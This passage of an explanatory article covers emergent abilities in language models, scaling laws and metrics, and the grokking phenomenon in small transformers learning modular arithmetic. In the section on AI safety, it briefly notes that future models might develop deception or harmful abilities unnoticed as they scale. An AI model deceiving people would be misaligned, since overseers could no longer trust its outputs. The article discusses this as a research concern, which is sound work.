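# Emergent abilities with model size, grokking during training, and the dispute over sharp thresholds

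## What do model size, training time and loss mean, and how is an ability scored?

In research on artificial neural networks, emergence is the appearance of an ability that smaller or less trained networks did not show. The word covers two cases. The first occurs across a family of language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text. The larger models succeed at a task that the smaller ones fail, and this could not be predicted from the smaller models' scores. The second, called grokking, happens within a single training run. A network memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones, and becomes good on new ones only after much more training. Both appear as a steep rise on a graph. Some researchers argue that many of the rises seen with model size come from the way people score the answers rather than from a sudden change in the models. Judging that argument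 requires some knowledge of what the graphs plot.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Model size, N, is the number of parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Counting conventions differ slightly, though this hardly matters for large models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) left out the parameters that store the vocabulary because the trends were cleaner without them, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counted all parameters.

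Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their 16 billion words of web text came to 23 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. D is the number of tokens a model processes during training.

At each step of training, the network predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and an algorithm calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce that error. "Training time" in this literature usually means the number of steps or tokens, not hours. A standard run in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments had 250,000 steps, each using a batch of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. That is about half a million tokens per step and 131 billion in total, or nearly six passes through their text.

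Training compute, C, is the total arithmetic that a run consumes, in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). For a standard language model there is a handy rule:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 comes from counting. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2N operations. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, another 4N. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the rule with a detailed count for six models and found the two within about 10% of each other. (Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For those, N in the rule is the number in use.)

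Chinchilla, for example, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained at DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need almost 19 years. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute, but it had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tasks. So a model with more parameters has not always had more training, and it is not always better.

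During a run, the training program periodically saves a copy of all the parameters. Each copy is called a checkpoint, and researchers can test it as if it were a finished model. But parameter updates normally shrink during a run, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the final loss is best when the shrinking ends roughly when the training does. A checkpoint from halfway through has missed the small updates at the end, so it does worse than a model whose whole run was planned to be half as long.

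Parameters start at random values, and the seed is the number from which the computer generates them. Two runs that differ only in seed have the same size, data and number of steps, but produce different networks. Comparing seeds takes little compute for small networks. It is usually impractical for the largest models because, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, developers can typically train them only once.

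Researchers hold some data out of training to test with. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens. A network has memorised if it does well only on its training data, and generalised if it also does well on the held-out data. For a large language model, the training and held-out losses are often close, because most of the text it trains on is text it has not seen before. Hoffmann and colleagues could therefore use the loss on incoming training text to estimate the loss on unseen text. In grokking experiments, the network trains repeatedly on the same limited set of examples, and the two losses can differ widely.

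### Loss, and how it falls with scale

At every position in a text, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the correct token got. Pretraining loss is the average over many positions:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(correct token at position t), summed over T positions

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate the loss using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.2 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.1 after "I really like" (these numbers are invented). The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 2.30.

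A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, because e raised to the power 2.30 is about 10. The model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Loss is therefore the natural logarithm of perplexity, and it is also called cross-entropy. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats perplexity and cross-entropy loss as equivalent measures, which is correct because each can be calculated from the other. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

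Loss falls with scale in a very regular way. Kaplan and colleagues trained models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion and found that, when neither data nor training time was the bottleneck,

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076 and N_c a constant.

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, whether the model grows from one million to two million or from one billion to two billion. The law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The same form holds for the number of training tokens, with an exponent of 0.095, and for well-allocated compute, with an exponent of 0.050.

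A pure power law would eventually take the loss to zero, which real text does not allow, because nobody can predict every next word. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore added a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the unpredictability of the text itself, the second term is the cost of having finitely many parameters, and the third is the cost of finite training. Their published constants turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the law. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its authors confirmed. With the corrected constants, the law gives these losses for three models trained on 20 tokens per parameter:

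| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (6ND) | Predicted loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2.63 | 13.8 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 2.17 | 8.8 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.97 | 7.2 |

Each row uses a hundred times the compute of the row above it, and the loss falls by less each time as it nears its floor of 1.82. The bottom row is an extrapolation, since the fit used models with up to about 16 billion parameters.

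Researchers are still revising the exact formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that the Chinchilla formula's predictions are off by several percent when a model is trained on far too many or too few tokens for its size. They raise the sum of the size and data terms to a power k before adding the floor, which lets the two terms interact. On one of their sets of runs, this cut the average error for the largest held-out models from 5.2% to 0.7%. In both formulas, predicted loss always falls smoothly as parameters or tokens increase, with no sudden steps.

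Loss depends on the test text and on how the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) divides it, so figures from different developers are hard to compare. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the obvious problems. Loss also describes only the product of pretraining, the long first stage of next-token prediction. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A finished assistant can therefore gain abilities while the loss of its underlying model stays the same.

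### From an answer to a score

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which is unrelated to any particular ability. To find out whether a model can add, a researcher gives it a set of addition problems, turns each output into a number, and averages the numbers. The rule for turning outputs into numbers is called the metric.

The correct answer to 347 + 285 is 632. Suppose a model outputs 622, the result of not carrying the 1 from the units column, and suppose that each digit is one token. The probabilities in this example are also invented. The model gives 0.9 to "6" as the first digit. For the second digit, it gives 0.6 to "2", 0.3 to the correct "3", and 0.05 each to "4" and "5". For the last digit, it gives 0.9 to "2" regardless of the second digit.

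Some metrics need a list of options, such as 632, 622, 642 and 652. In a common version of multiple-choice testing, the test program compares the probabilities the model gives to the options, without having the model write an answer. These four options differ only in the middle digit, so their shares of their combined probability are 0.3, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Metric | Rule | Score here | Perfect score |
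|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the whole answer is right, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 1 if the correct option has the highest probability, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of the correct answer | Product of the probabilities of its tokens: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.243 | 1 |
| Brier score | Sum of squared gaps between each option's probability and the truth: 0.7² + 0.6² + 0.05² + 0.05² | 0.855 | 0 |
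| Token edit distance | Fewest tokens to insert, delete or replace to reach the correct answer | 1 | 0 |

Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy are thresholded metrics, which turn a graded output into right or wrong. The other three are continuous metrics, which give graded credit. If the correct answer is 632, answers of 622 and 19 both get 0 on exact match, but their edit distances from 632 are 1 and 3.

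The negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct answer is the model's total loss on that answer. For a three-digit answer with probability 0.243, this is 1.41, the sum of the losses on the three digits.

Guessing also earns a different score on each metric. Blind guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions and practically nothing on exact match. On the Brier score, equal probabilities for all four options would give 0.75, so the model in the example scores worse than uniform guessing because it favours a wrong answer. Some definitions square only the gap on the correct option, which gives 0.49 for the example. Edit distance counts whole tokens, so it depends on the tokenizer and still changes in steps of one for any single answer. If three-digit numbers such as 632 and 622 were single tokens, every wrong three-digit answer would be one edit away from the correct one.

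### The two graphs

Claims about abilities that appear with size rest on a graph of finished models. The horizontal axis shows parameters or training compute, nearly always on a logarithmic scale, so that equal distances stand for equal multiples. The vertical axis shows loss or a task score. Each point is a separate network with its own random start, and often the only one of its size. If a family has a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model with none in between, the line connecting them is drawn without any data for the sizes between. The choice of horizontal axis also matters, because Gopher and Chinchilla sit almost together on an axis of compute but a factor of four apart on an axis of parameters.

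A chart with release dates on the horizontal axis can look similar but means something different. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses one such chart, in which OpenAI plotted the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Release dates alone don't show how much of the drop came from more compute and how much from better data or methods, and Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute.

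Grokking appears on a graph of a single training run. The horizontal axis shows training steps, sometimes on a logarithmic scale, and each point is a checkpoint of the same network, so researchers can add detail to the curve by saving more checkpoints. There are usually two curves, one for the training data and one for held-out data, and the gap between them shows how much of the network's success is memorisation. Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss both during single runs and across finished models. Their single-run curves cover models from a thousand to a billion parameters, and the larger models reach any given loss after fewer tokens. The end of each run supplies one point for the graph of finished models.

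## What was claimed about abilities that appear only in larger models?

The case for emergence with model size rests mainly on one survey of finished models, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Wei, Tay and colleagues gathered test results from several families of language models, most of them already published, and plotted the scores against training compute. On some tasks, every model up to a certain size did no better than guessing, and the next size up did much better. The survey defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack.

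They add two ideas to this definition. The first is that the score stays near chance until the model reaches some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. The second is that nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the trend of the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, called these properties sharpness and unpredictability, and argued that the choice of metric can make abilities seem to have both.

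Sharpness and unpredictability can occur separately. Water freezes abruptly but at a known temperature, so the change is sharp and predictable. A rise can also be gradual and unpredictable. Training models at every size in between might reveal a smooth curve, but Wei later replied to critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the flat part would still not show where the climb begins. Showing that a curve is smoother than it looked therefore undermines the claim of sharpness, but undermining the claim of unpredictability requires accurately forecasting the large model's score from the small ones.

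The definition also involves a fairly narrow kind of unpredictability. Extrapolating a score that stays at zero across small models will fail because there is no trend to extend, but another measurement of the same models might still give a usable forecast.

### Four of the cases

Most of the examples use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few questions with their answers, followed by a new question that the model answers without further training. The table shows four cases. LaMDA and PaLM are Google language models from 2022. The scores for addition, and the 60% for Gopher, come from Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022). *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, their paper, discussed some of the same results four months before the survey.

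| Task | Metric | Before the rise | After the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | Exact match | GPT-3: under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | GPT-3: 80% at 175 billion (3.1 × 10²³ operations) |
| Unscrambling the letters of a word | Exact match | LaMDA: close to 0% up to about 27 billion | LaMDA: clearly above 0% from around 68 billion (about 10²³ operations) |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Multiple-choice accuracy (chance is 25%) | Gopher: about 25% at 7 billion (1.3 × 10²² operations) | Gopher: 60% at 280 billion (5.5 × 10²³ operations) |
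| Word in Context, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | Accuracy (chance is 50%) | GPT-3 at 175 billion and Chinchilla at 70 billion: no better than chance | PaLM: well above chance at 540 billion (2.5 × 10²⁴ operations) |

Addition shows how loosely the word "threshold" can be used. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters, because the score first starts to rise there. But a model that gets 8% of sums right can't add usefully. Google Research's blog post about the survey, *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, describes GPT-3's curve for multi-digit addition as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters and puts the jump after that. A model that has an ability dependably can be more than ten times the size of one that shows the first sign of it.

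The published MMLU results don't show whether Gopher's scores jumped or climbed steadily, because there is no Gopher model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, a gap of about 40 times in size and 43 times in compute. Chinchilla has a similar gap, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Both families go from chance to well above it across their gaps. Their largest models differ in size but used nearly the same compute, so compute is the better guide to where they improved.

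Word in Context is better evidence of unpredictability, because GPT-3's developers guessed wrongly about what would improve performance on it. GPT-3 failed the test, and its scores stayed flat as the model grew. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or its training objective, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM reads in one direction, as GPT-3 does. Its 62-billion-parameter version used roughly as much compute as GPT-3, and increasing its size to 540 billion parameters was enough for a large improvement.

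To see how common such curves are, Wei and colleagues classified 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests written by many contributors. They listed 67 tasks as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly, and 45 as staying at chance for every model. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the results were too noisy or did not follow model size. Two of the researchers classified the tasks by judgement, and they acknowledge that "near-random" is partly subjective. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. A relatively low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, although arithmetic had supplied some of the first examples.

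The survey also counts techniques as emergent if they help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting on math word problems only once training compute reached around 10²³ operations. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks but improved much larger ones. Training models to write out their working for eight-digit addition helped from only 40 million parameters. The thresholds in the survey range from 40 million parameters to PaLM's 540 billion, so language models don't become capable at any single size.

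The threshold for a given ability also varies between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, even though both were trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this, but nobody had tested these factors separately because of the cost. They also note that the first reports put the threshold for learning to follow instructions at 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon taught an 11-billion-parameter model to do it. Their claim therefore applies to particular families of models trained in particular ways.

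### What happened to the loss on the same tasks

Wei and colleagues knew that a strict metric could hide progress. For six of the emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they compared LaMDA's usual scores with its cross-entropy loss on the correct answers. In all six, the loss fell as model size increased, even where the usual score stayed flat, which suggests that the small models were making progress that the score did not show.

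Three of the tasks required the model to write an answer: arithmetic, unscrambling words, and converting text from the phonetic alphabet. On these tasks, the loss improved with model size even while the error rate was nearly 100%. The loss changed more smoothly than the error rate, but its curve bent at about the size where the error rate began to drop.

The other three were multiple-choice tasks, where a smooth fall in loss does not always mean smooth progress towards the ability. As the models grew, the loss fell on both the correct and the incorrect options. Wei and colleagues explain this by saying that larger models assign fewer extreme probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model facing two options always gives 0.99 to one, chosen at random, and 0.01 to the other. Its average loss on the correct option is about 2.31. A model that gives both options 0.5 has a loss of about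 0.69, but is no better at identifying the right option. In the three tasks, the probabilities for correct and incorrect options moved apart only at a larger size, where accuracy also rose.

They also tried metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which counts short sequences of words shared with a reference answer. On the three written-answer tasks they tested this way, the rise appeared with every metric. They concluded that all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, and that it could not account for emergence on classification tasks. They also admitted that they could not use the loss to predict where the scores would jump. Their analysis showed small models improving in some respects, which weakens the claim that abilities appear sharply but not the claim that they appear unpredictably.

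### From physics to AI safety

The idea that a change in amount can become a change in kind is much older than language models. Wei and colleagues trace their general definition of emergence to *More Is Different* (1972), an essay in which the physicist Anderson argued against the view that only the study of fundamental laws is fundamental science. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same simple laws, but he objected to the assumption that anyone who knows those laws can work out how large systems behave. He wrote that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear".

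One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. About 30 billion times a second, the nitrogen passes through the base and turns the pyramid inside out. A similar molecule with phosphorus in place of nitrogen flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody observes flipping in a still heavier one, and a sugar molecule made by a living thing keeps its left- or right-handed form permanently. The same laws govern all these molecules, but nobody would expect from the laws alone that the large ones keep their shape.

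The flipping rate in this example falls gradually, but the result is a new property. Anderson also discusses sharp changes, called phase transitions, but these are mathematically sharp only in infinitely large systems. His main example of unpredictability is superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain it 30 years before they did. The difficulty there was in deriving behaviour from known laws, whereas Wei and colleagues call an ability unpredictable when extending the trend in smaller models' scores fails to predict the scores of larger ones.

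Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic saw a safety problem in the same pattern. Loss falls predictably with scale, but a new model's abilities are much harder to predict. They argue that both can be true because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes slowly. They compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to forecast than a particular day.

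Companies have a reason to pay for larger models because the loss is predictable, but the abilities are not, so tests on smaller models may miss a harmful ability that appears in a larger one. Its developers might not know to look for it. The three abrupt rises that Ganguli and colleagues took from earlier work were in harmless abilities, namely addition, MMLU and writing computer programs. Success at writing programs rose from 6% to 13% when a model grew from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters. To study a harmful ability, they had language models read descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and predict who would reoffend. They oppose using language models for this, and they present the experiment as an example of a harmful ability that can emerge unnoticed as models grow. They think the same probably happens in many settings where the harm is less obvious. Wei and colleagues repeated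 the warning, naming deception and the production of harmful content among the possible risks of future models.

This argument depends much more on abilities being unpredictable than on their appearing sharply. Suppose a dangerous ability develops gradually as compute grows tenfold. A company that trains its next model with ten times the compute would still encounter the ability all at once. It would be safer only if it could have predicted the change from its smaller models, or had trained and tested models in between.

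### A stricter definition

What happens inside the network when a score rises may not matter for safety, but Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think it matters a great deal for whether the word "emergence" applies. In their view, a system has an emergent property when a few summary quantities are enough to predict its behaviour. For example, an engineer can calculate how water flows from quantities such as mass and pressure, without following individual molecules. For a language model, the equivalent would be a compact internal mechanism that explains an ability without reference to billions of parameters.

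They list five conditions and expect an emergent system to meet at least some of them:

- adding more components produces a new internal organisation, with a simpler description
- the system goes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, into a new organisation
- the system forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them
- it discovers basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, from which it builds up the rest
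- what it acquires on one task helps it with different ones

None of these requires a jump in a test score. Krakauer and colleagues say explicitly that emergence needs no discontinuity.

The two definitions give different results for OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues treat this as a possible case of emergence, because the network had replaced long lists of moves with a compact model of the game. It does not qualify under Wei and colleagues' definition, because nobody had compared a larger network that had the ability with smaller ones that lacked it. The case is uncertain even under Krakauer and colleagues' stricter definition. Another group described the supposed board model as a large bag of separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and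 colleagues see only weak evidence that the network relied on it to predict moves.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that a sudden gain in performance is not necessarily emergent. For example, a computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last missing loop, and then work perfectly. GPT-3's addition meets the 2022 survey's definition of emergence, but its exact-match scores alone don't establish whether it meets Krakauer and colleagues' definition, because the model might have formed a general procedure for adding or accumulated many partial tricks.

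Each definition has a drawback. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects that the 2022 definition ignores internal causes, and imagines a world in which people had only ever trained large models. Those models would have the same abilities as ours, acquired in the same way, but nobody could call the abilities emergent because there would be no small models to compare them with. The objection is fair if emergence is supposed to be a property of a network, but it is weaker if the aim is to predict what the next model will do, which requires comparing models anyway. In practice, applying the stricter definition requires examining the network's internal workings. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, adopt it as their standard, and note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' full catalogue have never been tested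 against it.

### How people use the word now

Researchers still disagree about what "emergent" means. In *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) found several definitions in use. Besides the definition based on model size, some researchers called a property emergent if developers had not explicitly trained the model for it, and others if the model had learned it from its pretraining data. This last definition would cover nearly everything a language model does.

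The 2022 definition is still the usual starting point. *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, adopts it and credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison to a phase transition rigorous. That credit is generous, because Wei and colleagues use "phase transition" for any dramatic change that no one would have foreseen from smaller systems. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a physical transition usually depends on a single quantity such as temperature, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines its data and its many interacting parameters. Berti and colleagues go further and argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense.

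Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, quote the same definition but then define emergent intelligence mathematically, as the behaviour a model approaches when its data, parameters and training steps all grow without limit. By their analysis, models built like GPT-2 have such a limit and models built like GPT-1 do not, because their layers are constructed differently. This difference does not involve a threshold of size.

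Some researchers also use "emergence" for sudden learning within a single network. Ganguli and colleagues noted in 2022 that grokking resembles the jumps they had described, except that it occurs with more training rather than a larger model. Havlík counts grokking as emergence because a new ability appears even though the network stays the same size.

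## What is grokking, and what happens inside a network that groks?

OpenAI researchers first described grokking in a network more than 400,000 times smaller than GPT-3. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained the network, a transformer like those behind most language models, to fill in the gaps in tables of arithmetic. They took the name from a verb in a Robert Heinlein novel that means to understand thoroughly.

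### A table with half its entries missing

The arithmetic is modular, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and 50 + 60 gives 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. For division, x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. So 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1.

The division table modulo 97 has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. Power and colleagues trained the network on a random half of them and held out the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 12 comes after 11, so the network could learn the table's structure only from the entries.

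Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to get close to 100%. Held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. A run stopped at step 50,000 would have looked like an ordinary failure to generalise.

The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. Training and held-out accuracy rise more or less together when that share is large, but the delay grows very quickly as the share shrinks. Power and colleagues measured this on a table for combining rearrangements of five objects. When the network trained on 25–30% of the entries, removing one more percentage point added 40–50% to the median time to reach 99% held-out accuracy. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long. The time to learn the training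 entries hardly changed. On some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the training budget, even when it trained on 95% of the entries.

Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every parameter (or weight) slightly towards zero at each step, also made a large difference. Under this rule, a parameter stays large only if the loss keeps pushing it up. On the table of rearrangements, weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to the training method. But Power and colleagues left it out of the million-step division run to show how late generalisation can begin. Any explanation of grokking that depends on weight decay has trouble accounting for that result.

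### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes after it has grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch, or pass through the data. Accuracy on the held-out pairs approached 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

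The network had learned to add by turning numbers into angles. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and sums past 112 wrap around automatically because a full turn leads back to the start. The network uses several such circles, each with a frequency k, the number of times the count from 0 to 113 goes round the circle. The angles for the numbers a and b are A = 2πk × a/113 and B = 2πk × b/113.

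The calculation has four steps:

1. The input layer converts a and b into the cosines and sines of A and B.
2. The middle layers combine these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer compares that angle with C, the angle for c:
   cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C
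4. The output layer adds up the results for all the frequencies, with a weight for each.

The total for each answer is its logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of zero, so every wave peaks where c equals a + b.

The same method works by hand for 3 + 4 modulo 5, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each unit adds 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and the sines are −0.588 and −0.951. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809 and a sine of (−0.588 × 0.309) + (−0.809 × −0.951) = 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the position of 2. The table shows steps 3 and 4, with a second frequency added.

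| Possible answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone would give the right answer the highest score, but the wrong answers 1 and 3 would also get positive scores. Adding frequency 2 cancels those out. Extra frequencies matter far more modulo 113, where neighbouring numbers on the frequency-1 circle are only about 3° apart. With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network Nanda and colleagues examined used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these give the correct answer a total of 5 and each neighbour about −2.

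Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by deleting parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. The output layer reads ten patterns of activity from the layer before it, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing only those ten patterns raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

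Other networks learn variations on this solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer transformers use only a few frequencies, while simpler networks without attention use all the distinct frequencies, about half as many as there are numbers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same in a simple network with 512 neurons that added modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11. A neuron's random starting values determined its frequency, because the one that began strong and well aligned between the layers outgrew the others. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but most of the noise cancels when the network adds up hundreds of them.

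### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for them at earlier points in the same run. They divided the training into three phases.

The first phase, memorisation, lasted until about epoch 1,400. Training loss fell, but the network made no use of the five frequencies. During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the training and held-out losses both stayed flat, but deleting the five frequencies hurt the network's performance on its training data more and more. The network was gradually switching from memorised answers to rotation, even on questions it already answered correctly. During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and the held-out loss suddenly dropped.

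The circuit had therefore formed well before held-out accuracy rose. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised solution gets in its way. On a pair the network has never seen, memorisation contributes noise to the logits, and the correct answer from the rotation circuit can't win until that noise is weak enough. (Nanda and colleagues call measurements that reveal this kind of hidden growth progress measures.)

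The phases differ between networks. He and colleagues also found three stages when they held out a quarter of their modulo-23 table, but theirs were memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weight norm (the square root of the sum of all the squared parameters) fell while the circuit was forming. In He and colleagues' network, it was still rising when the held-out loss began its steep fall, because each neuron's main frequency was growing while weight decay shrank the others. Weight decay became the dominant influence only after about step 10,000, and slowly brought accuracy up to 100%. The two networks differ in design, modulus and the share of data used for training, so both descriptions can be right, but a falling norm is not a reliable sign that a general solution is forming.

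### Competing circuits under weight decay

A network that gets every training example right has little left to correct. An explanation of grokking has to identify what keeps changing the parameters after that point and why those changes lead to a general rule.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the quantity that training with weight decay minimises:

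total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × (weight norm)²

Here α is the strength of the weight decay. Even when the network gets every training answer right, larger logits still reduce the cross-entropy by making its answers more confident. But larger logits require larger parameters, which increase the second term. A circuit that produces large logits from small parameters therefore gives a lower total loss. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit efficient.

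A memorising circuit has to store every training example, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows. The rotation circuit generalises, and it needs the same parameters for 3,000 pairs as for 12,000. Above some critical amount of data, it should be more efficient than the memorising circuit. If it is also slower to learn, the network groks, memorising first and then gradually shifting weight from the memorising circuit to the rotation circuit as training continues.

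To test the claim about efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. These networks needed a larger weight norm to reach a given logit when there were more examples. In networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit, the required norm did not depend on the amount of data.

Varma and colleagues also used their theory to predict an effect nobody had reported, which they call ungrokking. If a network that has learned the whole addition table is trained further on only a small part of it, it should lose its general ability, even though it already answers those examples correctly, because memorising them is now the more efficient solution. In their experiments, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero when the amount of data was below a sharp threshold. The theory also implies that the strength of weight decay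 should not move this threshold, because it does not affect which circuit is more efficient, and the curves for different strengths almost coincided.

Near the critical amount of data, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six ended with held-out accuracy that had risen late and only partway, to 83% in one case, which they call semi-grokking. This is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking, because semi-grokking was possible under the theory but not required by it, and many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising completely.

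The theory's main difficulty is that it needs weight decay, and Power and colleagues' division run had none. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, may itself favour efficient circuits to some extent. They also do not explain why the network learns the general circuit more slowly.

### Large starting weights and late features

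Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already traced the delay to the size of the starting weights. They trained networks with the weight norm held fixed at each of many values. Plotted against the norm, training loss formed an L, high for small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. Held-out loss formed a U, low only in a middle range.

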